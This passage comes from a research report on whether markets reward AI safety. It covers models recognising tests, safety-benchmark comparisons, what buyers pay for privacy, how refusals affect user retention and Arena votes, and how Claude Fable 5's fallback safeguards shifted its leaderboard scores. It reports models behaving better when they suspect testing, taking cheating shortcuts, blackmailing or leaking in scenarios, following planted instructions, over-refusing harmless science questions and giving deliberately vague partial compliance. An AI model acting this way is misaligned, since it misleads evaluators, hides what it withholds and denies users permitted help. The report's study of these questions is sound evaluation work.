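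cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic had tried to find out for Mythos 5. It weakened three of the model's internal signals connected with testing, in 200 scenarios. When it weakened one of them, the model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more. The other two had smaller and less consistent effects, and so did unrelated signals that Anthropic weakened as a check. Test awareness probably made Mythos 5 look somewhat better than it was, but the experiment doesn't give a reliable estimate of the difference.

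Models seem to differ in how much their behaviour improves during tests, which can change their ranking. peralice gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with one extra sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut | Took it when told about the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

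Fable 5.2 cheated less often in both cases, but the extra sentence doubled its advantage from 23 points to 46. An easily recognised test would therefore greatly exaggerate the improvement. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and the table covers one task.

Other companies' models also recognise tests. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, describes the testing organisation Apollo's evaluation of Meta's Muse Spark. The model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had tested, and mentioned Apollo by name in its reasoning. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a study of open-source models that reason before answering, reports that test awareness significantly changed their safety behaviour and that the effect varied between models. A buyer therefore can't apply one correction to every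 company's results. Outsiders usually can't read the internal activity of a closed model, so they have to rely on the developer's measurements or on simple experiments like peralice's.

### Do safety scores measure more than capability?

In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues warned that apparent progress on safety benchmarks can be hard to separate from progress in general capability. A question about whether it is dangerous to mix two chemicals, for example, rewards knowledge of chemistry. If most safety tests worked like this, a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one, and a buyer would learn nothing from the safety score beyond what the capability scores already showed.

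Wang and colleagues examined this problem in July 2026 with up to 22 models released in 2024 or 2025 by nine developers. They measured the models' knowledge with MMLU and GPQA Diamond, and ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents. Only five models completed one of the safety benchmarks, so most of the findings concern the other three. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of other agents' work show something unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

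R-Judge turned out to have a serious flaw in its main score, called F1. This combines precision, the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its score would be

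2 × 0.527 × 1/(0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models with usable results, although such a model would be useless as a safety monitor.

The same benchmark can look like a test of knowledge or of something separate, depending on which score is used. On R-Judge, the F1 score had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU, while the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only +0.16. A warning about safetywashing would therefore be justified for the F1 score but not for the second score.

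The three benchmarks also ranked 18 models very differently. A few examples show how much depends on the choice of test (higher is safer in every column):

| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: resistance to planted instructions | AgentHarm: harmful tasks not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
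| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Meta's small Llama model had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and the worst score for recognising harmless records. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. GPT-4.1 nano was the best at resisting planted instructions but completed much more of the harmful tasks than Llama did. A company that wanted an agent to read email and one that worried about criminal customers could reasonably choose different models.

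Wang and colleagues found that safety scores can contain information that knowledge tests don't capture. They compared AgentHarm with a separate test of harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks. Across 19 models, the correlation between the two was +0.72 after they adjusted for knowledge, as measured by MMLU and GPQA. A model's tendency to help with harm on one test therefore helps predict its behaviour on the other. The estimate is rough, with a range of +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests also measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result doesn't show that a good AgentHarm score predicts honesty or resistance to planted instructions.

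More knowledge didn't reliably make a model safer. In fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of -0.44. The correlation weakened to -0.16 when the researchers added newer models, bringing the total to 40. Among those 40, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation that knowledge didn't explain in the blackmail and leaking results, and more than half in the jailbreak results. These figures are uncertain because each developer had only a few models in the comparison, but they suggest that a buyer could learn something by comparing companies.

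Working out how two safety benchmarks relate would take a fairly large comparison. Wang and colleagues found a strong trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm in their first seven models, with a correlation of -0.64, but it disappeared with 18 models, at +0.02. About a quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Most launch tables have fewer than seven models.

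### Shared tests that already allow comparisons

Some safety results do let buyers compare companies. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute ran the comparison in the Fable 5 card with Petri, an open-source tool that began at Anthropic and now belongs to Meridian. They used the same 173 starting scenarios for every model. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google graded each transcript, and the published score is their average, so no company's grader could decide the result alone. On most measures, including deception and flattery, Mythos 5 was roughly level with other recent Claude models and ahead of the competing models. However, recent Claude models mentioned more often that they might be in a test, so some of their lead may come from recognising the test.

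The institute also runs its own cyberattack exercises on several companies' models. It found that Mythos 5 did better than GPT-5.5 on expert-level tasks and broke into a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark also covers rival models, and independent groups publish broader safety rankings.

Capability scores have many of the same weaknesses, but buyers use them anyway, and several developers report them at every launch, which is an advantage over safety scores. In Li and colleagues' interviews, participants who worked in industry said they tested safety with internal attack exercises, user logs and feedback, which they could update constantly, rather than with published benchmarks. One participant said that companies often publicise safety benchmarks for PR, and that a good or bad score has no clear consequences.

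The benchmark builders also heard little about who used their work. One had planned to keep improving a benchmark but lost the incentive because he couldn't tell whether anyone had adopted it. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmarks, and he gave each dataset an expected expiry date. Five people, mostly from the researchers' own network, can't represent the field, but their accounts suggest that shared safety tests may go out of date because developers don't use them, which gives developers another reason to rely on private ones.

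## Do buyers choose safer models?

Buyers seem willing to pay for safety that protects themselves, and privacy is the best-studied example. There is much less evidence that they pay for safety that protects other people, and they often dislike the model refusals that provide it. Most of this evidence comes from surveys and experiments with individuals, so it may not apply to organizations such as banks or hospitals.

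### Whom does a safer model protect?

Some safety work protects the buyer. If an AI agent resists prompt injection, a stranger is less likely to get hold of its user's email. If a model invents fewer facts, a lawyer who relies on it is less likely to cite a case that doesn't exist. Developers also protect customers by keeping their conversations from leaking.

Other safety work protects people who have no part in the sale. A model's refusal to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack protects the possible victims, and work to keep AI systems under human control protects everybody. An honest customer gains almost nothing personally from these safeguards and may lose something. Claude Fable 5, for example, routed most biology questions to a weaker model.

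Suppose a safer model would prevent $1 billion of harm a year if all its 10 million customers used it, and that this harm would otherwise fall evenly on 330 million people. Each customer who switches to the model prevents $100 of harm, but the customer's own share of the benefit is only

$100/330,000,000 = $0.0000003

If the safer model costs $5 a year more, each switch is worth a net $95 to society, but a customer who counts only personal gains and losses wouldn't pay the $5. Some people will pay on principle, but a developer can't count on most customers to.

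The gap between what safety is worth to society and what it is worth to a single buyer is widest for the worst risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that a benevolent planner choosing for the whole population would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate human extinction. The estimate depends on the model's assumption that survivors would enjoy a very prosperous future. No customer can buy that reduction in risk, because one person's choice of chatbot barely changes it.

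### Which kinds of safety can a buyer see?

A customer who wants to pay for safety still has to know which model provides it. Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect before purchase, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge once they drink it. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them.

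Darby and Karni's typical example was repair work. A driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part or whether the mechanic fitted one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study of seven major operations. The average person was a third more likely to have one of them than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family, perhaps because doctors can judge whether an operation is necessary.

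A buyer can judge some kinds of AI safety much more easily than others:

| Kind of safety | Whom it mainly protects | Can the buyer judge it in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | The buyer | Partly, by checking them |
| Resistance to prompt injection | The buyer | Seldom, since an attack may leave no visible trace |
| Data security | The buyer | Seldom, since the source of a leak may be unclear |
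| Refusal of harmful requests | Other people | Only by sending such requests |
| Keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers | Other people | No |
| Honesty about its own actions | Both | Seldom, since successful deception goes unnoticed |

Over-refusals, by contrast, are obvious at once. A customer therefore experiences the cost of safeguards directly but has to take most of their benefit on trust. Suppose one in 10,000 documents contains planted instructions, and an agent with no resistance at all reads 1,000 documents. The chance that it never meets an attack is

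(1 - 0.0001)^1,000 = 0.90

so nine in ten customers of this defenceless agent would see nothing wrong.

Buyers who can't tell good products from bad may refuse to pay enough for the good ones. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes an experimental market in which buyers gain from a high-quality AI system and lose from a low-quality one, but pay the same price for both. Suppose a good system is worth $100 to the buyer, a bad one does $50 of damage, and 40% of systems are bad. An average purchase is then worth

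0.6 × $100 - 0.4 × $50 = $40

A buyer who cares only about the average will pay at most $40 for any system. A developer whose safety work raises its costs to $60 can't sell at a profit, even though its system is worth $100.

This difficulty also affects purchases people make for their own benefit. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Credence attributes* gives the example of food free of antibiotics and pesticides, which people want for their health but can't easily verify. Data security is similar, because buyers have a selfish reason to pay for it but can't see it. Protection against somebody else's weapon is harder to sell, because buyers also can't see it and get little of the benefit.

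### How many users leave after a refusal?

Simply comparing conversations with and without refusals would exaggerate the damage refusals do, because people who send risky requests tend to leave sooner anyway. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, dealt with this by using the randomness in models' answers. The same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another, so the difference in what users do next is a reasonable measure of the refusal's effect.

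Kireyev applied the method to two collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and checked whether each user sent another message after the model's first reply. The study covers 15 models in 19 combinations of model and user group, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal made users 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. For Koala-13B, an older model, the raw gap was 21 points, but adjusting for what people had asked shrank it to about 3, which could be due to chance.

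The original GPT-4 of March 2023 had the largest loss, 17.4 points. The loss fell to 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. It also depends on the users. When GPT-4o refused a request, the loss was 7.6 points in general traffic but only 2.9 in a sample with more risky requests.

Continuing a conversation doesn't mean the user is satisfied. In the sample of risky GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 78% of non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Some people who leave may also be criminals whom a developer doesn't want as users. Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products, because both collections come from sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. The models are also old, and the study measures whether people send another message, not whether they cancel a subscription. But votes on Arena also suggest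 that users prefer ordinary answers to refusals. Kireyev cites a 2025 study by Stefan Pasch in which ethical refusals won 8% of comparisons, against 36% for ordinary answers.

### Do people prefer a wrong answer to a refusal?

Some refusals protect the user, such as when a model declines to guess, but people may dislike these too. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, with answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Some answers were true and some deliberately false. The system refused zero, two or four questions, depending on the group, and some groups also saw a short explanation for each refusal.

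Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. They rated false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones on a five-point scale, but still rated their satisfaction with them roughly a point and a half higher than with refusals. When the system refused only two questions, explaining the refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, an explanation raised it only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance.

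Nahar and colleagues found that occasional refusals did not make people trust a model's other answers more, though a developer might hope they would make it seem more careful. However, half of the answers were false in every group, so the model that refused was no more reliable when it did answer, and participants were right not to trust it more. They also had no money or health at stake, and might have appreciated refusals more if a wrong answer could have hurt them.

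Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared ways of refusing. They gave 480 people an innocent or malicious reason for each request and collected 3,840 ratings of the responses. One request was for classic jokes, wanted either for a coffee-table book or as material that could offend a particular group. Each response was a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a suggestion of a safer topic, partial compliance (general information without details anyone could act on) or a full answer.

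People preferred full answers even when their assigned reason for asking was malicious. Partial compliance was the best alternative and reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The assigned reason made almost no difference, but participants were only playing a role, and many requests were mild.

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague answer with no statement that the model is refusing, so a customer may not realise that the model has held something back. Anthropic's first safeguard on AI research in Claude Fable 5 had the same drawback.

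### How much would people pay?

The clearest estimates of what buyers would pay are for privacy. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each participant chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in price, whether company staff reviewed conversations, whether the company used conversations for training, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

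Zou estimated how much each feature affected people's choices and divided that by the effect of a $1 increase in the monthly price. If a feature puts people off as much as an extra $5 a month would, avoiding it is worth $5 a month to them.

| Feature to avoid | Average value per month | Value for highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 | $15.24 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same as for other tasks |
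| Use of conversations for training | $2.97 | $4.35 |

These figures come from imaginary purchases, and people often spend more freely when they don't have to pay. Zou, who works at Profound, describes them as relative values rather than market prices. They are more useful as evidence that people object much more to a stranger reading their conversations than to a model learning from them.

The result also suggests a conflict between the two kinds of safety. Human reviewers can help a developer catch someone planning an attack, so a company that promised never to look at conversations would please its customers but might protect the public less. Zou's survey didn't measure how people would weigh the two.

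Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, used real money. Their 610 participants could take a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins or share personal data and get an AI-personalised basket worth 35. Fifty coins were worth a dollar. In most groups the data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would cost the participant 30 coins. With a 30% chance of a leak, the personalised basket was worth 26 coins on average:

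35 - 0.3 × 30 = 26

When participants knew the chance of losing money, about half chose the personalised basket. The share was similar in a comparison group that faced a random surcharge of the same size but no leak. When participants knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 56% of the comparison group still chose the personalised basket, but only 34% did so when their age, gender and income might leak. A vague privacy risk deterred more people than a known one, and customers of real AI products almost always face vague risks.

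Participants could then bid for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The label was worth at most 15 coins, the difference between the two baskets. People who had chosen the AI basket in the first round bid 17.7 coins on average, and the others bid 13.6.

This is the closest thing to a direct estimate of willingness to pay for safer AI, but it is probably weaker evidence about privacy than it seems. The comparison group bid about as much to avoid the random surcharge, so most of the amount may reflect a wish to avoid losing money. Fifteen coins was also the middle of the permitted range, which may have influenced people who weren't sure what to bid. The label was perfect, unlike any real one, and was worth no more than 30 cents.

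We found no direct estimate of what buyers would pay for a model that resists jailbreaks better or is less likely to help with a weapon. In *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, Lee and Yang (2025) registered a choice experiment for about 5,000 American adults. The features they list as varying between assistants include the provider, performance, access conditions and monthly fee, but not safety. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta included privacy in an experiment with 1,989 people and found that it affected demand, although the purpose of the assistant mattered most.

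### Do people act on their concerns?

More than 80% of the people in Zou's survey were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The concerned users who hadn't paid may still have been sincere, because customers can hardly reward a competitor for handling data better if they don't know what their current company does with it. About 60% of participants didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations. Those who knew used more protective tools, such as temporary chats and deleted histories, even after Zou adjusted for how concerned they were.

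Greater trust also doesn't always come with greater market share. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. But Claude was the main assistant of only 7% of users, compared with 58% for ChatGPT and 25% for Gemini. Many people had little chance to form an opinion of Claude. It was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, but for only 41% of non-users who had heard of it. Using Claude may increase trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to try it.

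*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about which everyday tasks they would hand over to an AI agent. People were more willing to delegate if they trusted the agent or expected to save money. Once the researchers accounted for such factors, concern about privacy had no separate connection with willingness. Privacy could still matter indirectly if people who worry about their data trust the agent less.

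*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice experiment with 829 people in Australia, China, Germany and the United States. Participants chose between AI systems for medicine, finance and education that differed on 11 ethical principles. Privacy, fairness and transparency mattered most overall, ahead of the principle that covers safety and preventing harm. Solidarity and environmental sustainability mattered least. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility, which includes accountability and legal liability. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people leave the rest to regulators.

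### Do large and regulated customers pay for safety?

A large organisation may have much stronger reasons to pay than an individual does. Suppose a company's agent reads 100,000 emails a month, ten of which contain planted instructions, and each successful attack costs the company $50,000. Replacing a model that falls for 5% of attacks with one that falls for 1% would save

10 × (0.05 - 0.01) × $50,000 = $20,000

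a month on average. A company that knew these numbers would pay a lot for the safer model, whatever it thought about protecting the public.

Large customers can also make safety less of a credence good. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, competition can keep sellers honest under certain conditions, including that customers can verify what they received or that sellers are liable for inadequate work. A bank can hire experts to attack a model before buying it and demand a contract that compensates the bank if the model leaks data, but a person with a $20 subscription can't do either. Hospitals and banks have more reason to insist on safety when regulators can fine them for exposing customers' records.

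The Decision Lab, a consultancy, argues more broadly in *Ethical AI as a Market Differentiator* that safer models reduce liability and help developers keep good staff. But the article opens with a counterexample. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would drop some of its guardrails for adult users, which the writer takes as a sign that many AI executives expect looser rules to help their businesses.

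There is little evidence on how organisations weigh safety against capability and price when choosing models, and a search found no independent survey from 2025 or 2026 that asked them. The chief information officers in the survey that Ganhotra cites look at benchmark scores, and privacy may be part of why customers pay more for closed models, but neither point shows how much weight organisations give to safety.

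Zou's figures give a rough idea of which assistants employers and schools pay for. Employers and schools provided paid plans to 20% of Microsoft Copilot's users, compared with 11% of Claude's and 7% of ChatGPT's. Yet people who ranked Copilot against ChatGPT or Gemini tended to trust Copilot less. An employer may choose Copilot for good security reasons that its staff don't know about, such as contract terms, or because it already buys other Microsoft software.

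## Do safeguards lower a model's leaderboard rank?

Safeguards can lower a model's score when a tester counts a refusal as a wrong answer, or when a voter prefers a rival that answered. Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case. When independent testers tried to score it in June 2026, its safeguards kept blocking their questions, so its rank depended on the subject of the test and on how the tester scored a blocked question.

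### Why did Fable 5 refuse harmless questions?

*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that what happened to a flagged request depended on how the tester reached the model. In Anthropic's own apps, including its coding tool Claude Code, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5. Most testers used the programming interface, where Fable 5 refused the request unless the tester had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded each switch in a log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

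The classifiers caught harmless science questions by design. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Medical research can look like weapons research. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of snake venom, and an attacker could describe a weapons project in similar terms. As a safety margin, Anthropic therefore had the classifiers block even requests that were very likely harmless. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

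An exam question about a virus or a toxin can easily fall within that margin. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

### How did testers score the blocked questions?

A tester could count Opus 4.8's answer towards Fable 5's score, count the refusal as a failure, or leave out every task that the safeguards had touched. The results show how much this choice mattered:

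| Test | Fallback answers counted | Refusals counted as failures | Untouched tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 75.14% (1st) | 74.92% | No figure |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | 93.18% (2nd) | 55.56% (94th) | No figure |
| Artificial Analysis index | 64.9 points (1st) | No figure | No figure |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | No figure | 22.8% |

On GPQA Diamond, the 37.6-point gap is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then got right, or roughly 74 of the 198. The Vals Index score fell by only 0.2 points because the index covers work such as finance and software, which seldom triggered the classifiers. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) puts the model about five points ahead of Opus 4.8 on the index, so the loss was too small to move it out of first place.

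Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, with the fallback turned on. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. On GDPval-AA, a set of office and professional tasks, it took over on only 2%.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53% with fallbacks on 9% of questions, while Opus 4.8 alone scored about 46%. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the blocked questions as on the rest, counting them as failures would have reduced Fable 5's score to about

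53 - 0.09 × 46 = 48.9

and it would still have come first. It would have lost first place only if Opus 4.8 had done unusually well on the blocked questions.

The safeguards hurt Fable 5 more on Agents' Last Exam, which reported that they intervened in about 35% of tasks, often partway through, and labelled science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate fell to 17.6%. With all tasks included, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%. GPT-5.5 led either way, but the safeguards doubled its lead from 1 to 2 percentage points.

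These figures don't fit together perfectly. A simple average of the two groups would give Fable 5 about 21%, so the testers probably weighted or classified some tasks differently. If they had counted every intervention as a failure, the score would have been about

0.65 × 22.8 = 14.8%

or roughly the level of Opus 4.8.

Counting fallback answers can also put a model first on a benchmark where it solved no tasks. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* describes this happening on the coding benchmark ProgramBench, where Opus 4.8 supplied every answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a fallback rate of 100% for that test too.

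As another safeguard, Anthropic keeps Fable 5's user prompts for 30 days, and for that reason the ARC Prize Foundation refused to test the model officially on ARC-AGI, its series of abstract reasoning puzzles. ARC Prize requires every provider to agree to keep no data, since leaked questions would spoil its private test. Fable 5 therefore had no verified ARC-AGI score, even though this safeguard doesn't make the model refuse any requests. The foundation tested another Anthropic model in July, so it had no general objection to the company's models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a record 30.2% for that model on ARC-AGI-3.

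### Do Arena's voters punish refusals?

A leaderboard based on votes has no rule for scoring refusals, so each voter decides how much a refusal matters. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) studied 49,938 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which the voter had sent a single request. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled the rest with about 88% accuracy.

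The study separates ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as saying the model can't look up today's gold price. It also counts disclaimers, where a model states a concern or limitation but still tries to help.

| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
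| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers, technical refusals won 13%, and ethical disclaimers won 27%. The disclaimers' win rate in the table is higher because some of their opponents had refused outright.

Voters were slightly more likely to prefer a refusal when the request was clearly inappropriate. Pasch ran the requests behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 30% of them. Refusals won 11% of votes on flagged requests and 7% on the others, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. On requests involving illegal activity, refusals won 15% of votes and half the votes were ties. Refusals that were one standard deviation longer also had a win rate about nine points higher, perhaps because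 they gave reasons or suggested alternatives.

Kireyev, whose own study found that some users leave after a refusal, notes that Pasch makes no causal adjustment. But both answers in each comparison respond to the same request, so the gap can't simply come from refusing models getting harder requests than their opponents. The result may not hold for other users or newer models, since Arena's visitors choose to take part and the models in the study are old.

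The effect on a model's overall rating is modest, because ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of answers. If a tie counts as half a win, an ordinary answer earned 0.515 points on average and an ethical refusal 0.285. A model that refused at the average rate would therefore lose about

0.027 × (0.515 - 0.285) = 0.006

points per comparison, which Arena's formula converts to about 4 rating points. A model that refused 10% of requests would lose about 16. That is still only a small difference in how often people prefer the model, but it could cost several places on a crowded leaderboard.

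The size of the penalty also depends on whether the judge is a human or an AI. A later study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did. A cautious model may therefore rank higher on a leaderboard that uses an AI judge than on Arena.

### Which score is fair to a customer?

The most relevant score depends on what happens to a customer's blocked requests. When a request is blocked in Anthropic's app, Fable 5 users get an answer from Opus 4.8, so the score that includes fallback answers is closest to what they receive. A company that uses the API without the fallback gets no answer to a blocked request, so the score that counts refusals as failures is more relevant. The score on tasks the safeguards didn't affect is most useful to vetted researchers for whom Anthropic has lifted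 the safeguards.

The three scores can be far apart. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, SRE Bench, fallback models helped with 195 of 262 tasks. The published percentages imply that 60 tasks succeeded, 28 of them without help. The same run therefore gives three different results:

- fallback answers counted: 60/262 = 22.9%
- refusals counted as failures: 28/262 = 10.7%
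- untouched tasks only: 28/67 = 41.8%

Vals AI published the first two figures. The 41.8% figure is the most favorable, but it covers only a quarter of the benchmark, and those tasks may have been easier than the rest.

If a developer knows that testers count fallback answers, it has a reason to provide a good fallback, which helps customers. But it has less reason to fix false alarms, because the older model's answers hide most of them. Customers could then pay for a new model and often get answers from the old one. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that rerouted requests still counted towards the bill.

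Counting refusals as failures gives developers a strong reason to remove false alarms. But it also rewards them for loosening safeguards that work, because stopping an attacker earns no points on a leaderboard of harmless questions. If the leaderboard leaves out blocked tasks instead, a developer loses nothing by blocking an entire subject, and could even gain if its model is bad at it.

Publishing the score with fallbacks, together with the share of tasks that needed them and the pass rate for each group, would tell a customer more than any single number. A customer who expects a share f of requests to trigger the fallback could then estimate

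success rate = (1 - f) × (rate without fallback) + f × (rate with fallback)

Based on the pass rates from Agents' Last Exam, a customer whose work triggers the fallback 5% of the time would expect to succeed on 22.5% of similar tasks. A biology laboratory whose work triggers it 90% of the time would expect to succeed on 18.1%, and might decide that Fable 5 isn't worth the higher price.

Anthropic's own scores for Fable 5 include fallback answers. Its system card for the model reports that 20.9% of attempts on the coding test Terminal-Bench switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, according to Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic says these switches are why Fable 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos 5.

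### Did fewer false alarms remove the penalty?

At first, false alarms increased. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 within a week of launch and later re-released it with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the two releases on Mercor's own benchmarks. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, the score fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. Nearly all the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from system records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Fable 5 kept first place, but its lead over Opus 4.8 shrank from about 20 points to 9.5. Of 480 professional tasks in fields such as law and banking, it solved 243, down from 246.

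Mercor attributes the drop in coding to the new classifier. The ten-point drop would also include the effect of any other change Anthropic made to the model, but the loss was concentrated in work that can resemble hacking, which fits Mercor's explanation. A developer can evidently change a model's score by retuning its safeguards after testers have published their results.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules to describe exempt harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

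Fable 5.1 followed in September. In its system card, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the safeguards still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Vals AI still found frequent refusals on biology and cybersecurity tasks. Counting tasks with fallback help as failures lowered the model's score from 85.0% to 79.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and from 67.87% to 66.85% on the Vals Index.

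The index penalty of one point is larger than the 0.2 points in June. But Fable 5's score on the index is now nearly nine points lower than at launch, so Vals AI appears to have changed the index in the meantime, and the two penalties aren't strictly comparable. A one-point penalty can still affect a model's rank. In the October standings in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, second, third and fourth place were within 1.2 points of each other, and Fable 5.1 was fourth.

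Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 first with 66 points, three ahead of Opus 5. Fallback models produced about 4% of the text. That figure can't be compared directly with the 8% for Fable 5, which is a share of tasks rather than text.

The penalty disappeared in some specialised tests, but refusals remained common in others. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Fable 5.1 on programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails. It tied for first place with 58 successes in 63 runs, and they noted that it "does security work now". But LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that the model's refusal rates on biology benchmarks depended on the software around it. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of the time in Claude Code and 49.3% in another harness, Pi.

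Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in November despite its safeguards. No tester appears to have published scores for Fable 5.2 both with and without fallback answers, so it isn't clear whether the penalty has shrunk since September.

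## What happens when a developer leaves safety results out?

A developer can avoid publishing a bad safety score by publishing none. Since early 2025 several leading developers have released models with late, incomplete or missing safety reports, and there is little sign that customers left as a result. Economists have argued that withholding results should instead backfire, because buyers will suspect the worst.

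### Why would silence hurt a seller?

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the classic argument, known as unraveling, in 1981. The research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explains it. Suppose every seller knows how good its product is and can prove it at no cost, but buyers can't tell good products from bad. If all sellers stay silent, buyers will pay each of them the price of an average product. The seller with the best product loses most from this, so it publishes its results.

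Buyers then realise that the silent sellers' products are worse on average than they had thought, and pay less for them. This gives the best of the silent sellers the same reason to publish, and then the next best. In the end only the worst seller gains nothing by publishing, and buyers correctly assume that a silent seller has the worst product. If this always happened, nobody would need a law to make companies report the quality of their products.

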